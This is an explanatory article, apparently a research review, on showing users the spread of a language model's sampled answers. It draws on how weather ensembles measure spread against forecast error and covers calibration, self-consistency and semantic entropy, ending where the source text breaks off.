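# Showing users the spread of an AI model's sampled answers, as forecasters show ensemble spread

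## What would it mean to show the spread of a model's answers?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one piece at a time and choose each piece partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. An assistant normally shows only one of them. Weather services have a comparable problem, because tiny errors in today's measurements can grow into large errors in next week's forecast. Since the early 1990s they have run the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions and looked at how far the runs diverge, which meteorologists call the spread. Some researchers who study how people use AI now propose that assistants do the same, by putting a question to the model several times and showing the user how the answers differ.

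### How a model draws an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After the phrase "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so one unusual word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

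The setting that controls how much chance enters is the temperature, written τ. The software divides every score by τ before the conversion, so that a token with score u gets a probability proportional to exp(u/τ). A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. For the four words in the textbook's example:

| Next word | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
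|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As the temperature τ approaches zero, the software comes to pick the most likely token every time. This should make the answer repeatable, but it usually doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which an open-weight Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. The paper traces the variation to the server, where the number of requests processed together changes the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how they are rounded. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving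 it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions don't conflict, and counting distinct texts would overstate the model's uncertainty. Measures such as semantic entropy therefore group answers by meaning before counting them.

Even developers often can no longer choose the temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's API accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for every model newer than Claude Opus 4.6. An error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows the same restriction for an OpenAI model. Repeated samples from such a model therefore show only the spread at the provider's fixed temperature.

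### What the chat window leaves out

A chat window resembles a conversation with a person, with one reply at a time. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, argue that people who see a single definitive-looking reply may wrongly assume that the model has one settled answer to each question. They built an interface that shows ten samples at once. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), which concerns image descriptions for blind and low-vision people, similarly criticises the single polished output, and adds that most displays of variation rely on colour and layout that a screen reader cannot convey.

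Specialists have this problem too. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models in their work. Many of them routinely drew five to ten samples to get a sense of what a prompt produces. Before she had programming access to a model, one researcher had her husband and a graduate student type prompts into ChatGPT by hand hundreds of times. Drawing several samples makes sense because someone who sees one output and then changes the prompt cannot tell whether the next output differs because of the change or by chance.

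A teaching game makes the hidden variation easy to see. In the web app of *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), students play Twenty Questions with a model that is supposed to have chosen an object. When asked whether the object was relatively small, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes, although nothing in the program had chosen one. The app's "Re-sample" button repeats the question with the earlier conversation unchanged, and the answers varied when it was pressed repeatedly.

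### The weather ensemble, and the proposal

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how that state will change. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors can grow large within days. Forecasters therefore run the computer model many times, with small changes to the starting conditions and often to the model itself. The full set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992 and, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, computes 51 members each time. Forecasters have more confidence in the outcome when the members stay close together than when they scatter. They can also estimate a probability by counting members. In an example from *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, a guide from the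 Met Office, Britain's national weather service, 6 of 24 members predict more than 5 mm of rain at some place, so the estimated chance of that much rain is 25%.

For an assistant, the equivalent would be to sample several answers to the same question and count how often each one appears. Suppose someone asks a question with a short answer, such as what year a bridge opened, and the software draws ten samples. Seven give answer A, two give B and one gives C. The agreement share is the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 0.7.

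Today the user sees one draw. If these counts reflect the model's underlying probabilities, that draw will be A seven times in ten. The rest of the time it will be B or C, probably in the same fluent and assured tone. Two people who ask separately will get different answers 46% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.2² − 0.1²), and neither will have any way of knowing it. With the spread on screen, both would see something like this:

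| Answer | Samples out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A | 7 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 1 |

The assistant could also put this in a sentence, such as "Most of my attempts gave A, but three of ten gave B or C." Either version shows the user that the model sometimes answers B or C, and gives someone who half remembers B a reason to look it up.

If seven of ten draws give the same answer, the 95% confidence interval for that answer's underlying share runs from about 35% to 93%. The share also depends on the temperature. Suppose a single token decides between A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so most sets of ten would look close to unanimous even though the model is the same.

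A deeper difference from weather forecasting is the source of the variation. ECMWF and the Met Office choose the variations between ensemble members to match the known uncertainty in their measurements and models. A language model's samples all start from the same question and differ because each is drawn at random from probabilities the model learned largely by predicting text. Nobody set those probabilities to match the chance that an answer is wrong. They may still match it to some degree, but establishing that requires evidence about language models.

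### Three signals that are easy to confuse

The spread among one model's samples is one way to quantify uncertainty, and disagreement between different models is another. The trade report *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models* describes a feature of the second kind, sold by the search company Perplexity. Model Council sends a question to three models at once, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and a further model combines their replies into one answer that marks where they agree and differ. On the bridge question, the result might be two votes for A and one for B, which would not show that the first model, asked repeatedly, gives A only seven times in ten. Sampling a single model can likewise miss disagreement between models. Three models might each repeat the same year in every sample, but each a different year, so that none shows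 any spread even though all three disagree.

The remaining signal is a confidence that the model states in words, such as "I am 95% sure". Researchers ask the model for it, for instance as a probability from 0 to 1 that its answer is correct (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). The model generates this number token by token, just as it generates the answer, and nothing forces the number to match how often the model would repeat that answer. So a model can state 95% for A and still give B or C in three samples out of ten. Sometimes the model gives no usable number. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared several confidence signals on 50 graduate-level science questions. He could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of them, but he could compute an agreement share for all 50.

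Studies that measure more than one of these signals measure them separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared stated confidence with accuracy. In a separate test, it put each question to the model 100 times at temperature 1 and checked how often the most frequent answer was right. Only the second test concerns spread, and a result about stated confidence, good or bad, does not apply to it.

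### Two questions, and the terms for answering them

Whether assistants should show spread depends on two things. The first is whether spread tracks error, so that answers are wrong more often when the samples disagree than when they agree. The second is whether people who see the spread use it well. Users who ignore or misread the spread won't benefit from it even if it tracks error well, and showing it harms users who take it seriously if it tracks error poorly.

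Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. When a well-calibrated source gives 80%, it is right 80% of the time. The same test applies to an agreement share if a reader takes it as a probability. Across all the questions on which the most common answer appears in seven of ten samples, the share is calibrated at that level if that answer is right 70% of the time, and overconfident if it is right only half the time. A source can also be underconfident. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) uses the example of a system that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Researchers often summarize calibration with a single figure, the expected calibration error, by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Calibration can't be judged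 from a single case, such as the year the bridge opened, because the answer is either right or wrong. As the Met Office points out about its own percentages, only a large set of forecasts can show whether they were any good.

As *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) explains, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on two questions, with agreement shares of 0.9 and 0.7, and wrong on two others, with shares of 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher share in three of the four pairs of right and wrong answers, all except 0.7 against 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer has a higher score than every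 wrong one.

Calibration and AUROC can vary independently. A model that gives every answer a score of 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the score doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Halving every score in the four-question example would change the calibration substantially but leave the AUROC at 0.75.

Signals from the same model can also differ widely in AUROC. In *Not One Belief* (2026), confidence stated in words scored 0.564, barely above chance, while the probability the model assigned to the text of its own answer scored about 0.85. The order reversed after the user tried to persuade the model, with stated confidence rising to 0.729 and the answer's probability falling to 0.630. Neither signal measures the spread among samples, but the reversal shows why it is misleading to speak of "the model's confidence" as if there were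 only one.

Appropriate reliance means that a person follows an adviser when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 questions and it gets 70 right. When she sees one answer to each question, she accepts all 100, including the 30 wrong ones, which is over-reliance. When she sees the spread, she rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers, but also 15 of the 70 right ones. Over-reliance has fallen by two thirds, but she now has to look up those 15 right answers or do without them. That trade is well worth making for drug doses, but may not be worth her time for the opening years of bridges. If a study reports only that people trusted the assistant less, readers can't distinguish this user from one who rejected 35 answers at random, which on average would be about 25 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

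## How well does ensemble spread predict forecast error?

The average spread of a good weather ensemble over many forecasts is within a few percent of its average error. Spread is a much weaker guide to the error on a single day, and much of that weakness would remain even in a perfect ensemble. Critics argue that day-to-day changes in spread are therefore of little use, but measurements at ECMWF suggest that they are modestly useful.

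### How forecasters create spread

Forecasters combine observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the atmosphere's present state, and they call this estimate the analysis. For each ensemble member, they make small changes to the analysis, called perturbations, which are about as large as the error they think it contains. They usually arrange the perturbations to cancel out on average, which keeps the starting ensemble centred on the best estimate (Feng, Toth and colleagues, *Ensemble forecasting*, 2024). ECMWF derives its perturbations from a set of parallel analyses, each with slightly different inputs, and from singular vectors, the patterns of change that the model amplifies fastest in the first days of a forecast (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, 2026).

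Forecasters also perturb the model itself. Even the best global models divide the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide, too coarse to represent individual clouds or gusts, so they use formulas to approximate the combined effect of such processes. ECMWF randomly perturbs the output of these formulas, differently for each ensemble member. *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* (Leutbecher, 2009) reports that an early version of this scheme had the side effect of making rain of more than 30 mm in six hours about three times as common in the tropics as in the unperturbed model. The scheme still improved ECMWF's probability forecasts, particularly in the tropics.

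Forecasters can also combine several models or several centres' analyses. Grimit and Mass's *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* describes an eight-member ensemble at the University of Washington in which each member starts from a different weather centre's data. Combining whole ensembles can produce too much spread. When Leutbecher pooled the Canadian, American, British and ECMWF ensembles, the spread exceeded the forecast error for about the first five days. He measured this on 500 hPa height, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. It is the altitude, usually around 5.5 km, at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals.

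Forecasters then compare spread with error and adjust the perturbations. After one revision of its model physics, ECMWF could make its starting perturbations 30% smaller, which removed an excess of spread in the first days. In a May 2026 upgrade, it changed the random physics specifically to reduce the spread of wind speeds near the ground. So the match between spread and error in today's physics ensembles partly results from decades of tuning.

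### The test for a reliable ensemble

Suppose that the M members of an ensemble and the true outcome are all independent draws from one probability distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The truth then behaves like one more member. The ensemble mean differs from μ by a random amount with variance σ²/M, because it averages M draws. The truth differs from μ by a random amount with variance σ². The two amounts are independent, so their variances add up:

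expected squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/M = (1 + 1/M) σ²

Forecasters don't know σ², but they can estimate it by adding up the members' squared distances from the ensemble mean and dividing by M − 1. (Dividing by M would give too small a figure, because the members lie closer to their own mean than to μ.) The estimate is called the ensemble variance, and its square root is the spread. In a reliable ensemble, therefore, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean equals (1 + 1/M) times the average ensemble variance.

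With ten members and a spread of 2 °C, the variance σ² is 4 and the ensemble mean has an expected squared error of 1.1 × 4 = 4.4, so its typical error is about 2.1 °C. With 50 members, the typical error is 2.02 °C. Leutbecher recommends correcting for ensemble size when there are 20 members or fewer. A single member picked at random would have a larger expected squared error of 2σ², or a typical error of 2.8 °C.

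The equality also requires that the forecasts have no consistent bias. If every member of the ten-member ensemble is 1 °C too warm, the typical error rises to about 2.3 °C while the spread stays at 2 °C.

Researchers often express the result as a ratio of spread to error, corrected for ensemble size. A ratio of 1 is ideal. Below 1 the ensemble has too little spread and is overconfident, and above 1 it has too much. To calculate the average spread, researchers should average the variances and then take the square root, rather than average the standard deviations. Suppose half of all days have a spread of 1 °C and half a spread of 3 °C. The average standard deviation is 2 °C, but the average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and its square root is 2.24 °C. In a large, reliable ensemble the typical error would also be 2.24 °C, so someone who averaged the standard deviations would wrongly conclude that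 the ensemble had about 11% too little spread. Fortin and colleagues made this point in a 2014 paper. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites that paper for the assumption behind the equality of spread and error, which is that ensemble members are interchangeable with each other and with the observations. The formula in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) also averages the variances before taking the root.

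Forecasters also use the rank histogram. For each forecast, they sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the observed value falls among them. With M members there are M + 1 possible positions, including below the lowest member and above the highest. If the observed value behaves like one more member, each position is equally likely, and the histogram over many forecasts is flat.

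With ten members, the truth should fall outside their range in 2 cases out of 11, or 18% of the time. If the members have only half the spread they should and the distributions are normal, the truth falls outside their range about 46% of the time. The extra cases go into the first and last bars of the histogram, which gives it a U shape. Too much spread produces a hump in the middle, and a consistent bias tilts the histogram to one side.

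An ensemble can pass both tests without helping anyone tell a good forecast from a bad one. Suppose a forecaster ignored current conditions and built an ensemble from 50 temperatures picked at random from past years for the same date. The actual temperature would behave like one more member, so the spread would match the error on average and the histogram would be flat. But the spread would be about as large before a settled week as before a stormy one. Leutbecher makes the same point about climatological forecasts, which are perfectly reliable on average but too broad to be skilful.

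He therefore uses a stricter test. He sorts the forecasts by spread, divides them into 20 equal groups, and compares spread with error in each group. In one-day forecasts of 500 hPa height for the winter of 2008–09, the ECMWF, British and American ensembles had too much spread when spread was large and too little when it was small, so their spread varied more than their error. The Canadian ensemble did best on this test, but its ensemble mean had the largest error of the four. For ECMWF, the match between spread and error improved with forecast length, and in an earlier winter it was close to ideal at five days.

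### Why spread reveals little about a single day

Suppose an ensemble is perfect and today's spread is 2 °C. The error will be a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2 °C. It will be smaller than 1.35 °C on half of such days, smaller than 0.25 °C on one day in ten, and larger than 3.3 °C on another one in ten. These figures are half as large on days with a spread of 1 °C, but if someone picks one day of each kind at random, the day with the smaller spread will have the larger error about 30% of the time.

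Grimit and Mass explain this by distinguishing uncertainty from error. Uncertainty is the whole distribution of possible errors, and the error observed on a given day is a single draw from it. A perfect ensemble correctly forecasts the width of that distribution, but one draw is not enough to check the width.

This limits how closely spread and error can correlate. Peter Houtekamer worked out the limit in 1993 for an ensemble whose spread is always right. Write a day's error as σz, where σ is the spread and z is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The absolute error is then σ|z|. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of z² is 1. Using E for an average over many days:

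covariance of spread and absolute error = √(2/π) × (E[σ²] − E[σ]²)

variance of absolute error = E[σ²] − (2/π) E[σ]²

The squared correlation r² is the covariance squared, divided by the variance of the spread and by the variance of the absolute error. The variance of the spread is E[σ²] − E[σ]², so one factor cancels:

r² = (2/π)(E[σ²] − E[σ]²) / (E[σ²] − (2/π) E[σ]²)

Houtekamer assumed that the logarithm of the spread is normally distributed from day to day, with standard deviation b. In that case E[σ]² equals exp(−b²) × E[σ²], and the formula becomes:

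r² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−b²))

The larger b is, the more the spread varies between days. The table's second column compares a day of unusually large spread (the 90th percentile) with one of unusually small spread (the 10th).

| b | Large spread ÷ small spread | Highest possible correlation | Share of variance in error explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.36 | 13% |
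| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.53 | 28% |
| 1.0 | 13 | 0.72 | 53% |
| no limit | no limit | 0.80 | 64% |

According to Grimit and Mass, b usually lies between 0.3 and 0.5 in real ensembles, so even an ensemble with no faults would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.5. The limit also depends on the measures used. Hopson, Weiss and Webster show in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill* that it falls from 0.80 to 0.58 if one correlates the variance with the squared error instead.

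Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued that the correlation between spread and error should be higher in places where spread varies more from day to day, so a low correlation doesn't show that an ensemble is bad. They found this pattern in forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). They also concluded that spread is most useful when it is much larger or smaller than usual for the place.

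In the same model, for a perfect ensemble with b = 0.5, a day at the 60th percentile of spread has a larger error than a day at the 40th only 58% of the time. For days at the 90th and 10th percentiles, the figure is 83%. A forecaster who mentioned spread only when it was unusually high or low would therefore lose little information about the likely error.

### What operational ensembles achieve

Grimit and Mass reviewed more than a dozen studies, on subjects from hurricane tracks to thunderstorm rain, and found that correlations between spread and accuracy generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. Correlations that high are above the ceiling for b = 0.5, but they are possible for quantities whose spread varies more. Under Houtekamer's formula, a correlation of 0.6 requires b to be at least 0.62. Rain is probably one such quantity, since ensemble members can hardly disagree much about a dry day.

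The correlation between ensemble spread and forecast error is easier to interpret alongside the highest correlation possible for the same forecasts. Hopson and colleagues estimated this maximum by treating one randomly chosen ensemble member as the truth. For ECMWF forecasts of rainfall in the Brahmaputra river basin, at four forecast lengths between one and ten days, the estimated maximum was 0.49 to 0.68. The actual correlations were 0.33 to 0.41, between about half and three quarters of the maximum.

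The other approach was to group the forecasts by spread, average the errors in each group, and then correlate spread with average error. Grouping averages out most of the randomness of single days, so a perfect ensemble has a correlation close to 1. ECMWF's results fell between those of a perfect ensemble and one with no skill, and improved for longer forecasts.

Grimit and Mass also tested which measure of spread best predicts forecast success, and their results are relevant to answers that are either right or wrong. They simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble with b = 0.5 and sorted the values into ten equally likely categories. A forecast succeeded if the truth fell into the predicted category. They tried to predict success from the variance, from the entropy across categories, and from the share of members in the most popular category, the ensemble's counterpart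 to the agreement share. The table gives the improvement over a method that ignores spread.

| Measure of spread | Predicting success or failure | Predicting the size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Share in the most popular category | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| Entropy | 9.5% | 1.7% |

The share and the entropy did about four times as well as the variance when the outcome was a success or a failure, but worse than the variance when the outcome was a size. The two columns use different scores, so figures can be compared only within a column. The gains are small even though the simulated ensemble is perfect. Grimit and Mass add that the share and the entropy perform worst in small ensembles, where they can take only a few different values.

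### How much is the variation in spread worth?

Even when spread tracks error, using it may barely improve a forecast. *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation* (Jewson, 2003) tested this with ECMWF's 51-member forecasts of daily temperature at London's Heathrow airport in 2002. Jewson turned the members into four kinds of probability forecast, centred on either a single member or the ensemble mean, with a width that was either fixed, based on past errors, or varied with the day's spread.

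A six-day forecast from the ensemble mean was about as good as a four-day forecast from one member, but letting the width vary with the spread helped very little. Measured by log-likelihood, the mean was about 4 times as useful as the spread in the shortest forecasts and roughly 100 times as useful in the longest. These figures may overstate the spread's value, because he fitted and tested the forecasts on the same data. On data he had not used for fitting, he could detect no benefit from the spread. In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, another paper from 2003, he concluded that people at this location who already bought a forecast based on the ensemble mean had no reason to buy the ensemble as well.

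Jewson acknowledges that one year at one airport is limited evidence, but his explanation, that forecast uncertainty varies little from day to day, could apply elsewhere. Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann (2003), in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*, found that raw spread varied by 20% to 55% of its average. After they corrected it statistically against past errors, it varied by only 5% to 20%. If the uncertainty is always close to 2 °C, a forecaster who assumes 2 °C every day does almost as well as one who uses the spread. Small variation also limits how strongly spread can correlate with error. Even if the corrected spread varies by 20% of its average, the top of that range, its correlation with absolute error can't exceed about 0.25.

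A correlation between spread and error can be statistically significant and still useless. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, Jewson's summary of his research, reports a significant link between the two at Heathrow, but using it brought only a tiny benefit. In *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, Jewson (2004) argues that even a strong correlation could be useless, because a correlation does not depend on how large the variations in spread are. That seems too strong. If errors are normally distributed, as his own statistical models assume, spread that varies by 10% can't have a correlation with error above about 0.13.

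Leutbecher made a similar comparison over a much larger area, using forecasts of north–south wind at about 1.5 km altitude across the northern mid-latitudes in the winter of 2008–09. He compared ECMWF's ensemble with a forecast that had the same mean but a fixed width, and scored both in two ways. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is very widely used for ensembles, measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome. The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, and it penalizes overconfidence severely. He expressed the benefit of varying spread in hours of lead time, so a gain of four hours means that the ensemble is as good as a fixed-width forecast made four hours later.

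| Score | Gain at 2 days | Gain at 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Logarithmic score | 0 hours | 11 hours |

For comparison, replacing the single unperturbed forecast with the ensemble mean and keeping a fixed width gained about 17 hours on the CRPS at five days. Leutbecher agrees with Jewson that the mean adds more than the variation in spread, but he finds a clear benefit from the variation at five days. He calculated that perfect knowledge of each day's uncertainty would gain between 3 and 5 hours on the CRPS at five days, so ECMWF was already getting about as much as it could from the variation. In the first two days, however, the logarithmic score was better with the fixed width than with the ensemble's own spread.

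The difference between the two scores comes from their mathematics. Leutbecher's formula gives an expected CRPS only 8% worse than the best possible if a forecast's spread is half what it should be, and 16% worse if it is double. A researcher who looks only at the CRPS will find that spread hardly matters, partly because errors in spread change the score so little.

### The critique by Feng, Toth and colleagues

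Feng and colleagues make the most far-reaching case against ensembles. Zoltan Toth, a joint first author, helped introduce the American ensemble in the early 1990s. They argue that case-by-case variations in spread have no effect on commonly used scores such as the CRPS, which they say depends only on the average spread. They also report that spread explains only about 10% of the day-to-day variation in error. Even this weak link, they suggest, may arise because spread and error both tend to be large when the weather is far from normal. If so, a statistical method that needs less computing could supply the same information.

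The first claim conflicts with Leutbecher's results, published 15 years earlier. He measured an improvement in the CRPS from varying spread, and his formula shows why there must be one. The expected CRPS for any given day is best when the forecast's spread equals that day's true uncertainty, so matching only the average uncertainty gives a worse score. The improvement is small, so the claim would be fair if it said "little effect" instead of "no effect".

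The 10% figure, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, is weaker evidence against ensemble spread than it seems, because even a perfect ensemble with b = 0.3 would explain only 13%. Feng and colleagues take the figure from Hopson (2014), *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, which argues that the correlation is misleading on its own and that researchers should compare it with its theoretical limit.

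Feng and colleagues present the third claim as a hypothesis, and there is some evidence for it. For the Brahmaputra, Hopson and colleagues built a simple statistical model in which the expected error depends only on how much rain the ensemble mean predicts. In their grouped test, this model did slightly better than ECMWF's spread for short forecasts and slightly worse for long ones. Spread therefore predicts rainfall error partly just because heavy rain is hard to forecast. A similar test for language models could check whether the spread of the answers predicts errors better than a simpler signal, such as the difficulty of the question.

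Feng and colleagues also ask how random perturbations could carry any information about an error that itself came from random noise in the observations. In the 180 forecasts they studied from NCEP's 20-member ensemble in the winter of 2017–18, every member was on average further from the truth than the unperturbed forecast for the first three and a half days. They attribute this to the atmosphere varying in so many independent ways that a random perturbation almost never points in the direction of the actual error.

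This is a serious objection to treating the members as alternative scenarios for the whole atmosphere. It is a weaker objection to using spread, which only has to match the typical size of the error, not its direction. In *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional ensemble with one from a generative AI model for very short-range rain forecasts over Belgium. Both ensembles had slightly too little spread, but the spread gave an estimate of the error at almost all spatial scales. Neither ensemble was much good at showing where the errors would be.

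Van Schaeybroeck (2015) also found evidence in favour of spread when he examined ECMWF forecasts over Europe in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*. For the upper air at intermediate lead times, the relationship between spread and error was consistent with a perfectly reliable ensemble. He also argues that a forecast of the error should itself be probabilistic, because errors vary so much even at a given spread. Like Leutbecher's work, this study predates the critique and so leaves part of it unanswered, in particular whether a statistical method could do as well for less money.

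### AI weather ensembles

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next. Most early ones produced a single forecast and were trained in a way that reduced ensemble spread. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that training a model to minimise its squared error encourages smooth forecasts without small-scale detail, which makes the members of an ensemble too similar. Brenowitz and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training versions of one model to forecast progressively further ahead. The error of the model's single forecasts fell substantially, but the spread of an ensemble built from them shrank at each stage, and the ensemble's probability forecasts improved much less.

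Newer systems learn to produce an ensemble directly. ECMWF's AIFS ENS, in operation since 2025, adds random noise inside the neural network and is trained to achieve a good CRPS. It beats ECMWF's physics ensemble by up to 25% on some measures. But Lang and Magnusson report that the first version had too much spread for a range of upper-air variables. They think this is probably because it started from the same perturbations as the physics ensemble. ECMWF chose those perturbations for the physics model, and the AI model makes smaller errors, so it may need smaller perturbations.

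ECMWF replaced this version on 12 May 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes a new training objective that works across several spatial scales and makes the forecasts more realistic, but it doesn't report whether the new version still has excess spread.

Evaluations of GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, partly disagree. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which introduced a competing model from NVIDIA, found that GenCast mostly had too much spread. *U-Cast* (2026), which introduced another competitor, ranked GenCast second among the systems it compared on how closely spread matched error. Both papers used forecasts for 2020, and their findings can both be true if GenCast's excess spread is small. The FourCastNet 3 model's own ratio of spread to error was near 1, but it had somewhat too little spread between about one and eight days ahead. This may be partly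 because all its members start from the same state.

Other AI ensembles vary widely in how well their spread matches their error. *HRRRCast* (2025) describes a regional model whose ratio of spread to error averaged about 0.6. It too relied on noise inside the model, and its developers plan to add perturbed starting states. Spread matched error much better in the ensemble from *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), which had an almost flat rank histogram. At ten days, the two outer bars held 4.6% to 5.2% of cases, against an ideal of 4%.

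In the same paper, the ratio for ECMWF's physics ensemble was within a few percent of 1 from the third day for every main variable except temperature near the ground. For that variable the ratio was 1.97 at one day, though at such short range the result depends heavily on which dataset is used as the truth. The best AI ensembles are therefore as accurate as the physics ensemble, but they don't consistently match it on spread.

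Adamov and colleagues show how much the spread of an AI ensemble depends on where noise is added to the model. They took AI models designed to give a single forecast and randomly changed their weights by a few percent to make ensembles. For one model, two versions of this method had nearly the same CRPS after ten days. But for forecasts averaged over the whole map, the spread was about 1.8 times the error in one version and 0.8 times in the other. No single place to add the noise worked for all four models they tried, so they had to tune each one separately.

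## How is the spread of written answers measured?

To measure the spread of a language model's written answers, researchers first need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, since they can't subtract sentences the way forecasters subtract temperatures. The simplest rule compares only the final answer, such as a number or a year. For free text, researchers usually use a language model to check whether two answers have the same meaning, and for long texts the model checks claim by claim.

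### Counting final answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, mainly as a way to get more right answers. The prompts lead the model to reason step by step and then give its answer after the words "The answer is". The software draws many samples, 40 in the main experiments, and extracts the final answer from each. It then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common answer.

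In one example, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the stops? Google's PaLM model answered 40 when it always picked the most likely token. Two of its samples reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

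On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, taking the most common answer from 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each sample's vote by its average token probability gave almost the same accuracy (74.1%), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its samples. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on these problems, and they proposed using it to estimate uncertainty.

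The extraction step has to ignore differences that don't change the answer. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) converts numbers to a common format so that 26 and 26.00 count as one answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to scientific answers that often run to more than a thousand tokens. It draws ten samples per question and uses a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each. For multiple-choice questions, the model assesses each option separately, and the follow-up prompt extracts whether it concluded that the option is correct. The method compares only conclusions, so a sample that reaches 25 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as agreeing with one that reaches 25 by correct reasoning.

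The agreement share also ignores how the remaining samples divide. It is 0.7 if seven samples give A and three give B, and also if seven give A and the other three give B, C and D. Entropy distinguishes the two cases:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of samples that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the different answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when all samples agree and highest when they all differ. The first case has an entropy of 0.61 nats and the second 0.94.

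### Grouping answers by meaning

Self-consistency needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or options. Wang and colleagues suggested that it could be extended to free text, given a good test of whether two answers agree. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar supplied such a test and called the resulting measure semantic entropy. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

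Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published the best-known version in *Nature*. It works as follows:

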